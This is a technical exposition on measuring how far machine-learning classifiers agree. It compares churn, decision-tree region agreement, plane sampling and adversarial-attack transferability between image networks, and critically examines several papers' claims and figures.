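CAPA can give two identical models a score of 0. Suppose both models put 0.8 on the correct option of every two-option question. The observed term is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and the baseline is also 0.68, so the score is 0. CAPA measures how often randomly drawn answers would agree, which is not quite the same as how close two sets of probabilities are.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared the probabilities directly and found that they differed substantially between runs, so churn was not just the result of near-ties between labels. They also proved that two networks can give an input different labels only if the total difference between their probabilities for it is greater than the smaller of their two confidence gaps. A network's confidence gap is the difference between its highest and second-highest probabilities.

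A related method compares the overall distribution of a network's outputs rather than its outputs on individual inputs. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, trained sets of 100 small networks to separate two CIFAR-10 categories. For each test image, they computed the gap between a network's two raw scores, before conversion to probabilities. They then compared the distribution of each network's gaps with that of the other 99 networks averaged together. Their measure is the smallest share of test points that must be discarded before a statistical test no longer detects a difference between the two distributions. Some networks with similar accuracy and churn had clearly different distributions, and one of them gave uncertain outputs on many more images than another.

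Comparing the distributions of the two networks' gaps can reveal differences that churn misses, but it can also miss differences, because a distribution does not show which input had which gap. If A's gap is $x_1 - 0.5$ and B's is $x_2 - 0.5$, their distributions over the whole square are identical, yet the networks disagree on half of it.

### What a test set can prove

Suppose two networks agree on all $n$ points of a test set, which were drawn independently from the data distribution and not used in training. If the true rate of disagreement is $d$, the probability of seeing no disagreement is $(1-d)^n$, which is at most $e^{-dn}$. When $d = 3/n$, this is at most $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$, which is 0.03% for 10,000 test points.

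This guarantee holds for any two networks, whatever happens inside them, but only for the distribution that produced the test points. If a new distribution makes no kind of input more than ten times as common as before, the bound grows at most tenfold. There is no bound if the new distribution produces inputs that never occurred before, as happened with the new cluster that separated networks A and B.

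The elliptic-curve test set does not fully meet these conditions. Isogenous curves have identical traces and the same rank, and 60.4% of the test curves are isogenous to a curve in the training set. Konda's most typical network is 99.7% accurate on these curves and 98.9% accurate on the rest, so the networks probably disagree more often on curves with no such duplicate. More importantly, the dataset already contains every curve of rank 0 or 1 with a conductor up to 10,000, so any curve outside it has a larger conductor or a higher rank. Larger conductors make the rank harder to detect from a fixed number of traces, and the networks would have to label a curve of rank 2 as 0 or 1. The 99.2% agreement indicates that replacing one network with another changes about one label in 125 within the range of the data. The 50 networks may well continue to agree outside that range, but this figure does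 not guarantee it.

This limit is easy to miss when a measure has "boundary" in its name. Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, define "algorithm decision boundary variability" as the probability that two training runs give different labels to an input from the data distribution, which is churn. To estimate it, they generated 100,000 artificial images for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a network trained to imitate the real ones. This sample is much larger than the usual test set, but it contains the same kind of image. The measure rose and fell with test error as training went on and as the training set grew, partly because two networks cannot disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. For A and B the variability would be zero, although their boundaries are different lines.

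## Decision trees compared over the whole input space

In *Rashomon Alignment*, Santos and colleagues measure region agreement mainly between decision trees. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests, such as whether a patient is over 50. Each result leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds a label. If every test compares one feature with a threshold, each leaf covers a box-shaped part of the input space, and a label's decision region consists of all the boxes with that label.

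In machine learning, the Rashomon effect is that models with similar performance can differ in their underlying structure. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, which shows one crime from four perspectives (*Can we Agree?*, 2023). A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of the best one's.

### Agreement on the data and across the space

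Let $S$ be the set of all inputs to which two classifiers give the same label. The distributional and geometric alignment introduced earlier are then $P(S)$ and $U(S)$, where $P$ is the data distribution and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the box that spans each feature's range in the training data. Since both measure the same set, there is a limit to how far apart they can be:

$$|P(S) - U(S)| \le \max_{E} |P(E) - U(E)| = \text{TV}(P, U).$$

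The right-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of inputs $E$. Since $S$ is one of those sets, its two probabilities can't differ by more than this distance.

For the two-cluster data that networks A and B classify perfectly, the distance is 0.875, because seven eighths of the square contain no data. The actual gap between the two alignments is 0.5.

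The bound is most useful when the data fill the space fairly evenly. If there are ten features and the data occupy only the middle half of each one's range, they fit into $0.5^{10}$ of the box, or about a thousandth, and the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.999. A bound that large rules out almost nothing, because the quantity it limits can't exceed 1. The bound can be tighter for small trees, because only the features that at least one of the two trees uses affect where they agree, so we can compare the two distributions on those features alone.

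Santos and colleagues constructed synthetic examples in which accuracy does not predict geometric alignment. In one, a support vector machine (a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points) and a neural network are both 94% accurate but agree on only 45% of the space. They must agree on at least 88% of the data, because their error rates add up to 12%. Almost all of their disagreement across the space is therefore in regions with little or no data.

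In the other example, by contrast, two classifiers disagree more on the data than over the whole input space. A logistic regression, which separates two labels with a straight boundary, and a decision tree agree on 95% of the space, but their accuracies differ by 12 percentage points, so they must disagree on at least 12% of the data.

This second example contradicts a claim that Santos and colleagues make about their main experiment. They write that two models that agree uniformly across the whole space must also agree on any subsample of it, including the test set, and use this to explain why no dataset showed high geometric but low distributional alignment. The claim holds only when the agreement is perfect. If all the data lie in a square that covers 1% of the space, and two classifiers disagree throughout that square but nowhere else, they agree on 99% of the space and on none of the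 data.

A weaker version is true if the data are nowhere more than $r$ times as dense as uniform points. The share of the data on which two classifiers disagree is then at most $r$ times the share of the space on which they disagree. For the two clusters $r$ is 8, so 95% agreement across the square guarantees only 60% agreement on the data. With many features, $r$ can easily be in the thousands. Even if two classifiers agree on all of 1,000 uniform points, they could still disagree on about 0.3% of the space, by the $3/n$ rule from the previous section, and all the data could lie in that 0.3%.

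### Pruned and unpruned trees on 92 datasets

In their main experiment, Santos and colleagues compared two versions of a decision tree on each of 92 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection often used to test learning algorithms. One version could keep splitting its training examples into smaller groups. In the other, a pruning algorithm replaced some of the tree's questions with leaves. Pruning is a common way to keep a tree from fitting noise in its training data.

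The Python Package Index (PyPI) page for *ralign*, the study's software, describes the set-up. The datasets have 32 to 4,600 examples and 4 to 649 features, and come from fields such as medicine, finance and signal processing. Each dataset was split into five parts, and each part served once as the test set for trees trained on the other four. For every split, the experiment measured distributional alignment on the test set and geometric alignment on 1,000 uniformly distributed points.

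The sampling error from using 1,000 points is small. Turney showed in *Bias and the Quantification of Stability* that an agreement estimated from $n$ random points has a standard deviation of at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.6 percentage points here. The test sets add more noise, since each test part in the smallest dataset has only six or seven examples, and the same formula then gives about 20 percentage points.

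The correlation between the two alignments across the datasets was 0.745. Distributional alignment was mostly close to 1, while geometric alignment was spread from 0 to 1. On several datasets, the trees agreed on more than 80% of the data but less than 30% of the space. Pairs of trees with higher output agreement therefore tended to have more similar regions, but output agreement was a poor estimate of how similar those regions were.

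Geometric alignment had a correlation of 0.514 with the difference in accuracy (the pruned tree's minus the unpruned tree's), so pruning tended to reduce accuracy less when the two trees agreed on more of the space. A straight-line fit on one of these quantities would explain only about a quarter of the variance in the other (r² = 0.26).

Datasets with a small accuracy difference and low geometric alignment are the most relevant to whether equally accurate classifiers can divide the space differently. PyPI describes these datasets as rare, and explains that two models with very different regions are unlikely to reach the same accuracy by chance. But the study sorted the datasets into four groups by splitting both quantities at their medians. Apart from ties, this forces this group to be exactly as large as the group with a large accuracy difference and high alignment. If the two quantities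 were roughly normally distributed, a correlation of about 0.5 would put some 15 of the 92 datasets in each of these two groups, which isn't especially rare.

### How much of the pruned tree was left

The results also depend on how hard the trees were pruned. The method used, cost-complexity pruning, charges a tree a fixed price $\alpha$ for each leaf. The price is worth paying only if the extra leaves make the groups of training examples sufficiently purer. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, part of the documentation for the software library that trained the trees, gives the price at which each question stops being worthwhile:

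$$\alpha_{\text{eff}}(t) = \frac{R(t) - R(T_t)}{|T_t| - 1}.$$

Here $R(t)$ is the impurity that would result from replacing question $t$ with a single leaf, $R(T_t)$ is the total impurity of the leaves currently below it, and $|T_t|$ is the number of those leaves. Each leaf's impurity is weighted by the share of training examples that reach it. The algorithm repeatedly removes the question with the lowest $\alpha_{\text{eff}}$, along with everything below it, and stops when the lowest remaining value is above the chosen $\alpha$.

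The pruning path lists the values at which part of the tree is removed. The last and largest value removes the first question, which leaves a single leaf. *Post pruning decision trees with cost complexity pruning*, a scikit-learn example on breast cancer data, discards this value, 0.327, because it produces a "trivial tree". In this example, test accuracy is highest at a value of 0.015.

According to the PyPI page, Santos and colleagues' experiment selected $\alpha$ within each training set by making a further 80/20 split and taking the largest value on the pruning path, which the page describes as the most aggressive pruning that the data support. If they computed the path from 80% of the training examples but grew the final tree from all of them, the last pruning step might or might not apply to the final tree.

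Suppose half of the examples belong to each of two classes, and the first question divides them into two equal groups that are each 90% pure. A common measure of impurity is the chance that two examples drawn at random from a group, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0.5 before the question and 0.18 after it, so $\alpha_{\text{eff}}$ for the first question alone is 0.32. Computed on 80% of the examples, the value might be 0.33, and pruning the full tree with it would leave a single leaf. If the value were 0.31, the first question would survive and the tree would have two leaves. So the experiment probably compared full trees with trees that had one or a few leaves.

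A tree with one leaf gives every input the most common label in its training data. Its geometric alignment with the full tree is the share of the box in which the full tree outputs that label. This could produce the study's most striking cases. For example, a full tree might label a patient ill if any of three test results is in the upper half of its range. If 90% of patients have three low results, a tree that always outputs "healthy" agrees with the full tree on 90% of the data. But only one eighth of the box has three low results, so the trees agree on 12.5% of the space. Both figures would reflect where the full tree puts its labels, not how two learned boundaries differ, because the one-leaf tree has no boundary.

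Similarly, class imbalance could explain part of both correlations. When one class makes up most of the data, a one-leaf tree loses little accuracy and agrees with the full tree on most test examples. The full tree may also give the common label to more of the box.

But the pruned trees probably didn't all have just one leaf. With two equally common classes, a one-leaf tree would agree with an accurate full tree on only about half the data, whereas most of the measured values were close to 1. Either many of the datasets are very unbalanced or many of the pruned trees kept at least one useful question. Counting the leaves in each pruned tree would show which.

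As A and B showed, two trees can agree on most of the data and still disagree across much of the input space, however many leaves they have. We can't tell from the experiment how often this happens between trees that someone might seriously consider using. A fairer test would choose $\alpha$ by accuracy on held-out examples and then compare only pairs with nearly equal accuracy, which is also closer to the meaning of a Rashomon set.

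### The case for uniform sampling

Santos and colleagues want a measure that doesn't depend on the data distribution, because how often two classifiers agree on the data can vary with the mix of inputs.

Turney made a related argument in 1994. His group had used decision trees to predict low yield in a manufacturing process, and process engineers used the trees to understand the causes. The engineers had good reason to think the causes stayed much the same over time, so they lost confidence when new batches of data produced radically different trees, and showing them that the trees were accurate did not restore it.

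Correlation between features is one source of this instability. If two features rise and fall together, small chance variations in the training data can determine which one a tree uses. Two trees that differ in this choice will agree on data in which the correlation holds, so, as Turney points out, the difference shows up only on test points without the correlation. Uniform sampling removes the correlation by drawing each feature independently. Networks A and B are an extreme case because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are almost perfectly correlated in their data.

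Turney illustrates the point with the story of a philosopher who defined a person as a featherless biped, until a pupil brought in a plucked chicken. "Person" and "featherless biped" applied to the same things in the philosopher's experience but have different meanings, and only an example from outside that experience could show the difference.

One objection to comparing decision trees over the whole input space is that most of the inputs in it never occur. Many points sampled uniformly from the space are not just unusual but impossible, such as a six-year-old with four children. Users have no reason to care how a classifier labels these points, and the training data gives the learning algorithm no basis for choosing their labels. The problem gets worse with more features, because a larger share of the points is impossible. Smooth image networks give nearly all random images the same label,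 so testing them on uniformly sampled points reveals little about how they divide photographs.

The study used one-hot encoding, which replaces a feature such as colour with one column per category. A red object has a 1 in the "red" column and a 0 in the others. According to its PyPI page, the software treats every column with two observed values as a separate feature and samples it from those values. A sampled object can therefore be both red and green, or have no colour.

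With $k$ categories, only $k$ of the $2^k$ possible combinations are valid, which is 38% for three categories, 16% for five and 1% for ten. With three features of five categories each, fewer than one sampled point in 250 is valid in all three.

These impossible points can make equivalent trees look different. Suppose the colours are red, green and blue. One tree outputs 1 if the object is red and 0 otherwise. Another outputs 0 if the object is green, 0 if it is blue, and 1 otherwise. They agree on every object that has exactly one colour, but on only four of the eight combinations of zeros and ones, so their geometric alignment is 50%. Sampling one category per feature would bring the alignment to 100%.

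For numerical features, what counts as uniform sampling depends on the scale. Suppose two trees decide whether a patient needs treatment from the number of virus particles in a millilitre of blood, which ranges from 1 to 1,000,000. One uses a threshold of 1,000 and the other a threshold of 10,000. If we sample the number itself uniformly, the trees disagree on 0.9% of points. Doctors often work with the logarithm of this number, which runs from 0 to 6, and if we sample that uniformly, the same trees disagree on 17%. So geometric alignment depends on the scale chosen for each numerical feature, although it does not depend on how often inputs occur. It also depends on the most extreme training examples, because they set the size of the box.

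Agreement measured over a uniform distribution is therefore a poor predictor of how often two classifiers will disagree in use. The support vector machine and the neural network agree on 45% of the space, but they may disagree on far more or far less than 55% of next year's inputs. The measure is much better suited to detecting when two classifiers rely on different features, even if they agree on the data.

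A less drastic option for that purpose is to shuffle each original feature separately among the real examples, before any one-hot encoding. This would remove the correlations but keep realistic values for each feature, give every object exactly one colour, and make the result independent of the units. A and B would agree on 50% of the shuffled examples, the same as with uniform sampling. Shuffling would still produce some impossible combinations, such as the six-year-old with a pension, and the result would now depend on the data.

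Whatever the sampling rule, accuracy also needs to be checked, because two trees can agree without being accurate. Turney notes that a learning algorithm can be perfectly stable by always producing the same output. Two trees pruned to a single leaf with the same label would agree on 100% of any space, but neither would be of much use.

### Comparing trees without sampling

Decision trees don't require sampling, because their regions are boxes. Skwerer and Zhang (2015), in *Computing affine combinations, distances and correlations of recursive partition functions*, give an algorithm that merges two trees into one. It starts with the boxes of the first tree and divides them wherever the second tree's splits cut through them. Each tree then has a constant label inside each resulting box, so adding up the sizes of the boxes where the two labels match gives the exact region agreement.

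If we write A and B as trees, each has a single split, and merging them gives four equal boxes. A and B assign the same label in two of the boxes, so they agree on 50% of the input space. Merging two trees with 100 and 50 leaves produces at most 5,000 boxes, which a computer can compare quickly. If one tree has a single leaf, the merged tree has the same boxes as the other tree.

An exact calculation still needs a rule for weighting the boxes. Skwerer and Zhang require the user to supply a measure on the input space, uniform or otherwise. Their method removes sampling error, but people can still disagree about which measure to use.

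*An Approach to Evaluating Learning Algorithms for Decision Trees* (Xiao, Nguena Timo and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar construction for binary features. Its "distinguishing tree" follows both trees at once, keeps track of the answers so far, and compares the two labels whenever it reaches a leaf in both. If the labels differ, those answers describe a group of inputs on which the trees disagree. If the labels match at every leaf, the two trees are equivalent on every possible input. With 30 features there are about a billion inputs, but there are usually far fewer rules to compare, because most rules leave many features unspecified.

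To test learning algorithms, Xiao and colleagues generate random trees, produce training data from them, and measure how closely the learned trees match the originals over the whole input space. Weighting every input equally is easier to defend here, because the original tree defines a correct label for each one. The UCI datasets provide no correct label for inputs that never occur.

The list of disagreements is often more useful than the percentage. For the two trees that classify coloured objects, the list would include "red and green" and "no colour", which anyone can immediately dismiss. For A and B, it would be "$x_1$ above 0.5 and $x_2$ at most 0.5" and "$x_1$ at most 0.5 and $x_2$ above 0.5". An engineer who knows where the inputs come from can judge whether either case will occur.

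## Image classifiers compared by their decision boundaries

The decision regions of an image network are not boxes that an algorithm can merge, as those of a decision tree are, and uniform sampling of the input space produces almost nothing but static. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) sampled a part of the input space that extends beyond the test images but stays near real photographs. Later work on the boundaries of image classifiers builds on this paper.

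### Why random images reveal little

Somepalli and colleagues first looked at how networks trained on CIFAR-10 label images made of random pixels. Each network assigned very few of the ten labels. DenseNet, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image), labeled all of these images as birds. A vision transformer (ViT), which processes the image as a sequence of patches, labeled them as frogs or automobiles.

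A lemma in the same paper gives a reason for this. Let $f$ be one output of a network, such as its probability for "bird", and let each of an image's $n$ numbers lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that $f$ is smooth in the sense that, for any two images $x$ and $y$,

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le \frac{L}{\sqrt{n}}\,\lVert x - y\rVert.$$

The longest distance between two images is $\sqrt{n}$, so $L$ limits how steeply the output can change relative to the size of the whole space. The lemma states that for an image of uniformly random pixels, $f$ is within $t$ of its median value with probability at least

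$$1 - \frac{L\,e^{-2\pi n t^2/L^2}}{\pi t\sqrt{n}}.$$

For a small colour image, $n = 3{,}072$. With $L = 10$ and $t = 0.1$, the probability is at least about 0.92.

The proof starts with the set of images for which $f$ is at or below its median. This set fills at least half of the input space, and in thousands of dimensions nearly every point is close to any set that large. If an image is within $t\sqrt{n}/L$ of the set, the smoothness condition keeps its output at most $t$ above the median. With the numbers above, that distance is only 0.55, whereas the longest distance in the space is 55. The output is therefore rarely much higher than the median, and the same argument applied to the images at or above the median shows that it is rarely much lower.

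The figure of 0.92 is a little too high. The geometric inequality at the start of the proof shows that 92% of the space is within 0.55 of the set, but the argument has to work from both sides, and up to 8% can fail on each, which leaves about 0.84. The exponent in the lemma is also twice what the inequality supports. The last line of the proof has the smaller exponent, which gives 0.78. This doesn't change the qualitative point.

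A bigger problem is that trained networks are much less smooth than $L = 10$. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that changes of length 0.25 could reduce a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 2%. If the network starts out nearly certain of the right label, its probability for that label has to fall from almost 1 to at most 0.5 within that distance. This requires an $L$ of about 110 or more, and the lemma then guarantees nothing. So the best evidence that real networks hardly vary over random images comes from testing them on such images.

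### Planes through three photographs

Three images define a plane through the input space, just as three points do in a room. Every point on the plane is a weighted combination of the three images, with weights that add up to 1. Somepalli and colleagues took the idea from mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels. Mixup's success suggested that decision boundaries have structure between data points as well as near them.

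To compare two networks, they drew three training images at random and laid a rectangle over the plane, slightly larger than needed to contain all three. They had both networks label 2,500 points in the rectangle and computed the share of points with equal labels. Then they repeated this for 500 triplets, or 1.25 million points in total, and averaged the shares. In symbols, the reproducibility score is

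$$R(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\frac{|f(S,\theta_1) \cap f(S,\theta_2)|}{|S|}\right].$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two networks, $T$ is a triplet, and $S$ is the set of points sampled from its plane. The set $f(S,\theta)$ contains each point paired with its label, so a pair is in both $f(S,\theta_1)$ and $f(S,\theta_2)$ exactly when the two networks give that point the same label.

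The paper calls this score "intersection over union", but the formula divides by the number of points, not by the size of the union. If two networks agree on 80% of the points, the formula gives 80%. The two sets together contain $1.2|S|$ different pairs, so intersection over union would be $0.8/1.2$, or 67%. The score is therefore region agreement measured on points sampled from random planes, and it can be compared directly with output agreement on a test set.

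Somepalli and colleagues computed the score for networks of the same architecture trained from different random starting weights. The results below are for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). ResNet-18 and VGG are convolutional networks. MLPMixer, like ViT, works on image patches, but it combines them using learned weights that are the same for every image.

| Network | Test accuracy | Least possible agreement on test images | Agreement on planes |
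|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.30% | 90.6% | 83.74% |
| VGG | 93.13% | 86.3% | 80.92% |
| MLPMixer | 82.04% | 64.1% | 66.51% |
| ViT | 75.49% | 51.0% | 75.13% |

The third column is 100% minus the sum of the two networks' error rates, which is the lowest possible agreement between them on the test photographs. For ResNet-18 and VGG, agreement on the planes is below this minimum, so two such networks must agree less often on the planes than on the photographs. The other two architectures make too many errors for the same argument to work.

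ViT is less accurate than MLPMixer but more reproducible, so higher accuracy doesn't always mean a higher reproducibility score. With ten labels, a score of 84% may also seem further from chance than it is, because each plane passes through three training images, and networks that have fitted their training data will usually agree at and near those points.

### Architecture, width and training method

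Decision boundaries differ between architectures, and the differences persist when the random seed changes. Somepalli and colleagues trained seven architectures three times each and coloured the same plane by the label each network predicted. The convolutional networks had similar boundaries. ViT and MLPMixer consistently had an "automobile" region where the convolutional networks had none. Fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, divided the plane into many more regions.

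The reproducibility scores between architectures follow the same pattern. Skip connections, which pass a layer's input around the layer unchanged, made little difference. ResNet and DenseNet have them and VGG doesn't, but all three had similar decision regions. The most reproducible network in the study was also the widest, a ResNet with thirty times the usual number of filters per layer.

ResNet-18 is right on 95.30% of test images and ViT on 75.49%, so the two must give different labels to at least 19.8% of them. The researchers conclude that these networks have dramatically different decision boundaries but make similar predictions on test data, and the accuracy figures contradict the second claim. Two ResNet-18s with different seeds are a better example of networks with similar accuracy and different decision regions, since they disagree on 16% of the sampled points.

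The training method also affects the score. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, favours parameters that still work well when changed slightly. Adding it to SGD raised agreement from 83.74% to 87.22% for ResNet-18 and from 80.92% to 84.21% for VGG, but only from 75.13% to 75.19% for ViT, whose accuracy fell slightly. The paper also reports that SGD gives more reproducible boundaries than Adam, another common training method. This holds for ResNet-18 and ViT, but the boundaries of VGG and MLPMixer were slightly more reproducible with Adam.

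Distillation, which trains a "student" network to imitate the outputs of a trained "teacher", made the two networks' decision regions more similar. In almost every combination of architectures, the student agreed with its teacher on more of the planes than did a network that had the same starting weights but learned from the ordinary labels. The student therefore also reproduces some of its teacher's behaviour on inputs outside both networks' training data. This is an advantage for an engineer who needs a smaller replacement for an existing network, and test accuracy would not reveal it.

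### Fragmented regions near the interpolation threshold

Width doesn't always make boundaries more reproducible. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of many widths, from one filter per layer in the first block to the standard 64, and gave 20% of the training images a random wrong label. Test error fell until a width of 4, rose to a peak at 10 and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, where a network has just enough capacity to fit all its training data.

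At each width, they counted the connected pieces of the decision regions in each plane and averaged the count over 1,000 triplets. The count peaked sharply near the threshold, and agreement between seeds fell sharply at about the same width. Narrower and wider networks had fewer pieces and much higher agreement. When all the labels were correct, the count had a smaller peak near a width of 7, and agreement dipped slightly.

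Most of the extra pieces near the threshold seem to be unnecessary for fitting the data, which would explain why two training runs don't put them in the same places. A network needs small regions around the mislabelled images to reproduce their wrong labels, but wide networks reproduce nearly all of those labels with fewer pieces. The researchers also measured how far 5,000 images were from the edge of their regions in random directions. Beyond a width of 10, the regions around mislabelled images grew, even as test error fell.

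Whether an architecture learns similar boundaries each time it is trained depends on its width and on label noise. ResNet-18 does so fairly well at its standard width on clean data, but badly at a sixth of that width with noisy labels. High reproducibility does not necessarily mean that a network is good. Very narrow networks also agree well with each other, but networks too simple to fit their data have fewer ways to differ.

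### Testing whether an attack on one network fools another

Another way to compare decision boundaries is to start at a photograph and move towards a point that the network misclassifies, rather than choosing points on a plane. An adversarial attack does this by making a small change to the image, chosen so that the network mislabels it. If a second network also mislabels the changed image, the attack transfers. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses attack transfer to measure how similar two networks are.

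They start with images that both networks, $A$ and $B$, label correctly. For each image $x$ with correct label $y$, they make one version, $x_A$, that is meant to fool $A$ and another, $x_B$, that is meant to fool $B$. The attack takes 50 small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, and no pixel value may change by more than 8/255 of its range. Then they test each network on the image made for the other:

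$$\text{SAT}(A,B) = \log \max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\ \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x \in X_{AB}} \big(\mathbf{1}[A(x_B) \ne y] + \mathbf{1}[B(x_A) \ne y]\big)\right\}.$$

$X_{AB}$ is the set of images that both networks label correctly before any attack, and $\varepsilon_s$ is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The score is the logarithm of the percentage of attacks that transfer, after averaging that percentage over both directions. If every attack transfers, the score is $\log 100$, or about 4.6.

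Hwang and colleagues compared 69 ImageNet networks on 5,000 images. They included only networks with an accuracy between 79% and 83%, and left out those with unusual training, such as extra data. This suits the question of whether equally accurate classifiers are equivalent better than a comparison between networks 20 points apart. The average score between the 69 networks was 2.73. They also compared networks of the same architecture that differed in their training:

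| What differs | ResNet-50 score | As a percentage | ViT-S score | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 4.23 | 69% | 4.21 | 67% |
| Settings such as learning rate | 4.05 | 57% | 4.22 | 68% |
| Training regime | 3.27 | 26% | 3.44 | 31% |

Undoing the logarithm gives these percentages, so they are typical values rather than exact averages. Converted the same way, the value of 2.73 between different architectures is about 15%. Training regimes here include training without labels and different ways of altering the training images.

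Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture contributes most to the differences between networks, and that seeds and settings contribute little. This ranking is clear, but the logarithm in the score makes the effect of the seed look smaller than it is. A score of 4.23, out of a maximum of 4.6, means that nearly a third of attacks on one ResNet-50 fail on another that differs only in its seed.

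To find out which parts of an architecture matter, researchers described each network by 13 features and trained a model to predict the similarity scores from the differences in those features. The basic type of network (convolutional, transformer or another kind) mattered most. The design of the first layer, which turns pixels into features, mattered about as much as the choice of activation function. Grouping the networks by their scores also produced recognisable families, such as one made up mostly of ResNets and closely related networks.

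### The case against plane sampling

Hwang and colleagues give three reasons to prefer attacks to planes. The first is that attacks take less computation. With 500 triplets of 2,500 points each, comparing two networks by planes takes 2.5 million passes through a network. They put their own method at 510,000 passes, about a fifth of that, but they count only one pass per attack step. Each step needs a forward pass to compute the output and a backward pass to find out how to change the image. Counting both brings the total to about a million, so planes take about 2.5 times as many passes as attacks.

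Their second reason is variance. For one pair of networks, they repeated each measurement on ten random samples. The plane score had a standard deviation of 1.54 percentage points with 100 triplets. The share of attacks that transferred had a standard deviation of 0.77 points with 5,000 images, which took a similar amount of computation by their count. They didn't test the 500 triplets that Somepalli and colleagues used, but sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the standard deviation for 500 triplets would be about 0.7 points. The two methods are therefore probably about equally noisy at the sample sizes each team used. The same noise matters more for the plane score, though, because its values for different pairs of networks are closer together.

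Finally, they object that planes can't cover ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has only 120 possible combinations of three classes, so 500 triplets can cover all of them, but the 1,000 classes of ImageNet have 166,167,000. This objection is weaker than it seems, because estimating an average from a random sample doesn't require including every combination. Missing combinations matter much more to someone who wants to know about three particular classes, but they can choose planes through those classes.

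Hwang and colleagues tested which similarity measure best predicts how much two networks gain from averaging their scores. Across all 2,346 pairs of the 69 networks, less similar pairs gained more, but the correlation was −0.32, so similarity explains only about a tenth of the variation in the gain. Combining five networks from different families reduced errors by 14.11%, compared with 14.01% for five networks picked at random. In a test with eight networks, similarity measured by plane sampling was almost unrelated to the gain.

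But gains from combining networks come from disagreements on real photographs. Two networks could have very different decision regions away from the data and still gain nothing from being combined, so this test doesn't show which method compares boundaries better.

### What planes and attacks each miss

A point halfway between two photographs looks like a double exposure, perhaps a frog with a faint aeroplane across it. Such images hardly ever occur and have no correct label, so it's not obvious why a network's labels for them matter. Blends of the three images lie inside the triangle between them, which covers at most 35% of the rectangle. Everywhere else, at least one image has a negative weight. If the three images are equally far apart, the images in one corner are close to the third photograph plus half the difference between the other two.

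However, the labels of these points don't seem arbitrary. If they were, training directly on blends, as mixup does, should change them a lot. Somepalli and colleagues compared networks trained with and without mixup and found 77.4% agreement on planes for ResNet-18 and 80.8% for ViT. The ResNet-18 figure is only somewhat lower than the agreement between two ordinary training runs.

Planes have a less obvious weakness when two features always occur together, because they preserve any linear relationship that holds throughout the data, even where they extend beyond it. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were equal at every point in the two-cluster data for networks A and B, they would also be equal in every weighted combination of those points, even with negative weights. A uses $x_1$ and B uses $x_2$, so the two networks would agree on every sampled point, even though they disagree on half of the square.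 Similarly, no blend of photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand produces a cow on plain sand.

Comparing classifiers by whether attacks transfer between them avoids this problem. The shortest way to fool A is to move $x_1$ across 0.5, which doesn't change B's output. No attack on either classifier transfers to the other, so the score is the lowest possible.

Attacks don't detect differences that lie beyond the part of the boundary they reach. For example, the altered version of A with a third neuron disagrees with A in a triangle covering about 11% of the square. Attacks that move a data point just across $x_1 = 0.5$ nearly always transfer between the two networks, because the triangle is elsewhere. The networks would therefore score as almost identical on this measure.

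A successful transfer also doesn't show that two networks' boundaries are in the same place. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.7, whereas Paiton and colleagues found boundaries within 0.25 of nearly all images. An attack can therefore go well past the first network's boundary. If it also fools the second network, both are easy to fool in that direction, but their boundaries could be at different distances along it. The measure also doesn't require the two wrong labels to match, although Hwang and colleagues found that networks with higher scores made the same mistake more often.

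Attacks also have to work on the network they were made for, as they nearly always do for ordinary networks. Scores based on several other kinds of attack were closely correlated with the original scores. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels, makes attacks much harder. A low score between two adversarially trained networks could therefore mean that their boundaries differ or that the attacks were too weak to fool either network.

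### Boundary distance and curvature

An attack finds one nearby point on the boundary, but the boundary may be close in many directions. Paiton and colleagues measured how many. For each of 100 test images from CIFAR-10, they searched for the shortest change that makes the network misclassify it. Then they searched for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then at right angles to the first two, and so on until they had 50 changes. They also used a binary search to find the boundary along random directions between these.

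The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. For a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, changes of up to 0.25 reduced accuracy from 95% to 2% in the first direction and to 10% in the tenth. So most images had at least ten perpendicular directions in which the boundary was no more than 0.25 away. This contradicts the idea that adversarial images are rare, isolated points. A transfer test, which tries one change per image and network, therefore samples very little of the boundary around each image.

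Adversarial training moved the boundary further away. In the first direction, changes of up to 0.25 reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 91% to 80%. The boundary was also flatter. Paiton and colleagues measured this with principal curvatures, which are how strongly a surface bends in each of a set of perpendicular directions along it, and are all zero for a flat boundary.

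Paiton and colleagues report that the training method affects distance and curvature much more than architecture or accuracy does. Hwang and colleagues found architecture more important than training, but the two teams varied different things. Paiton and colleagues compared ordinary with adversarial training on two sizes of ResNet, which Hwang and colleagues would consider closely related. Hwang and colleagues compared many kinds of architecture and left adversarial training out of their main experiment. When they compared five adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, the average score was 3.15, or about 23%, even though all five had the same architecture.

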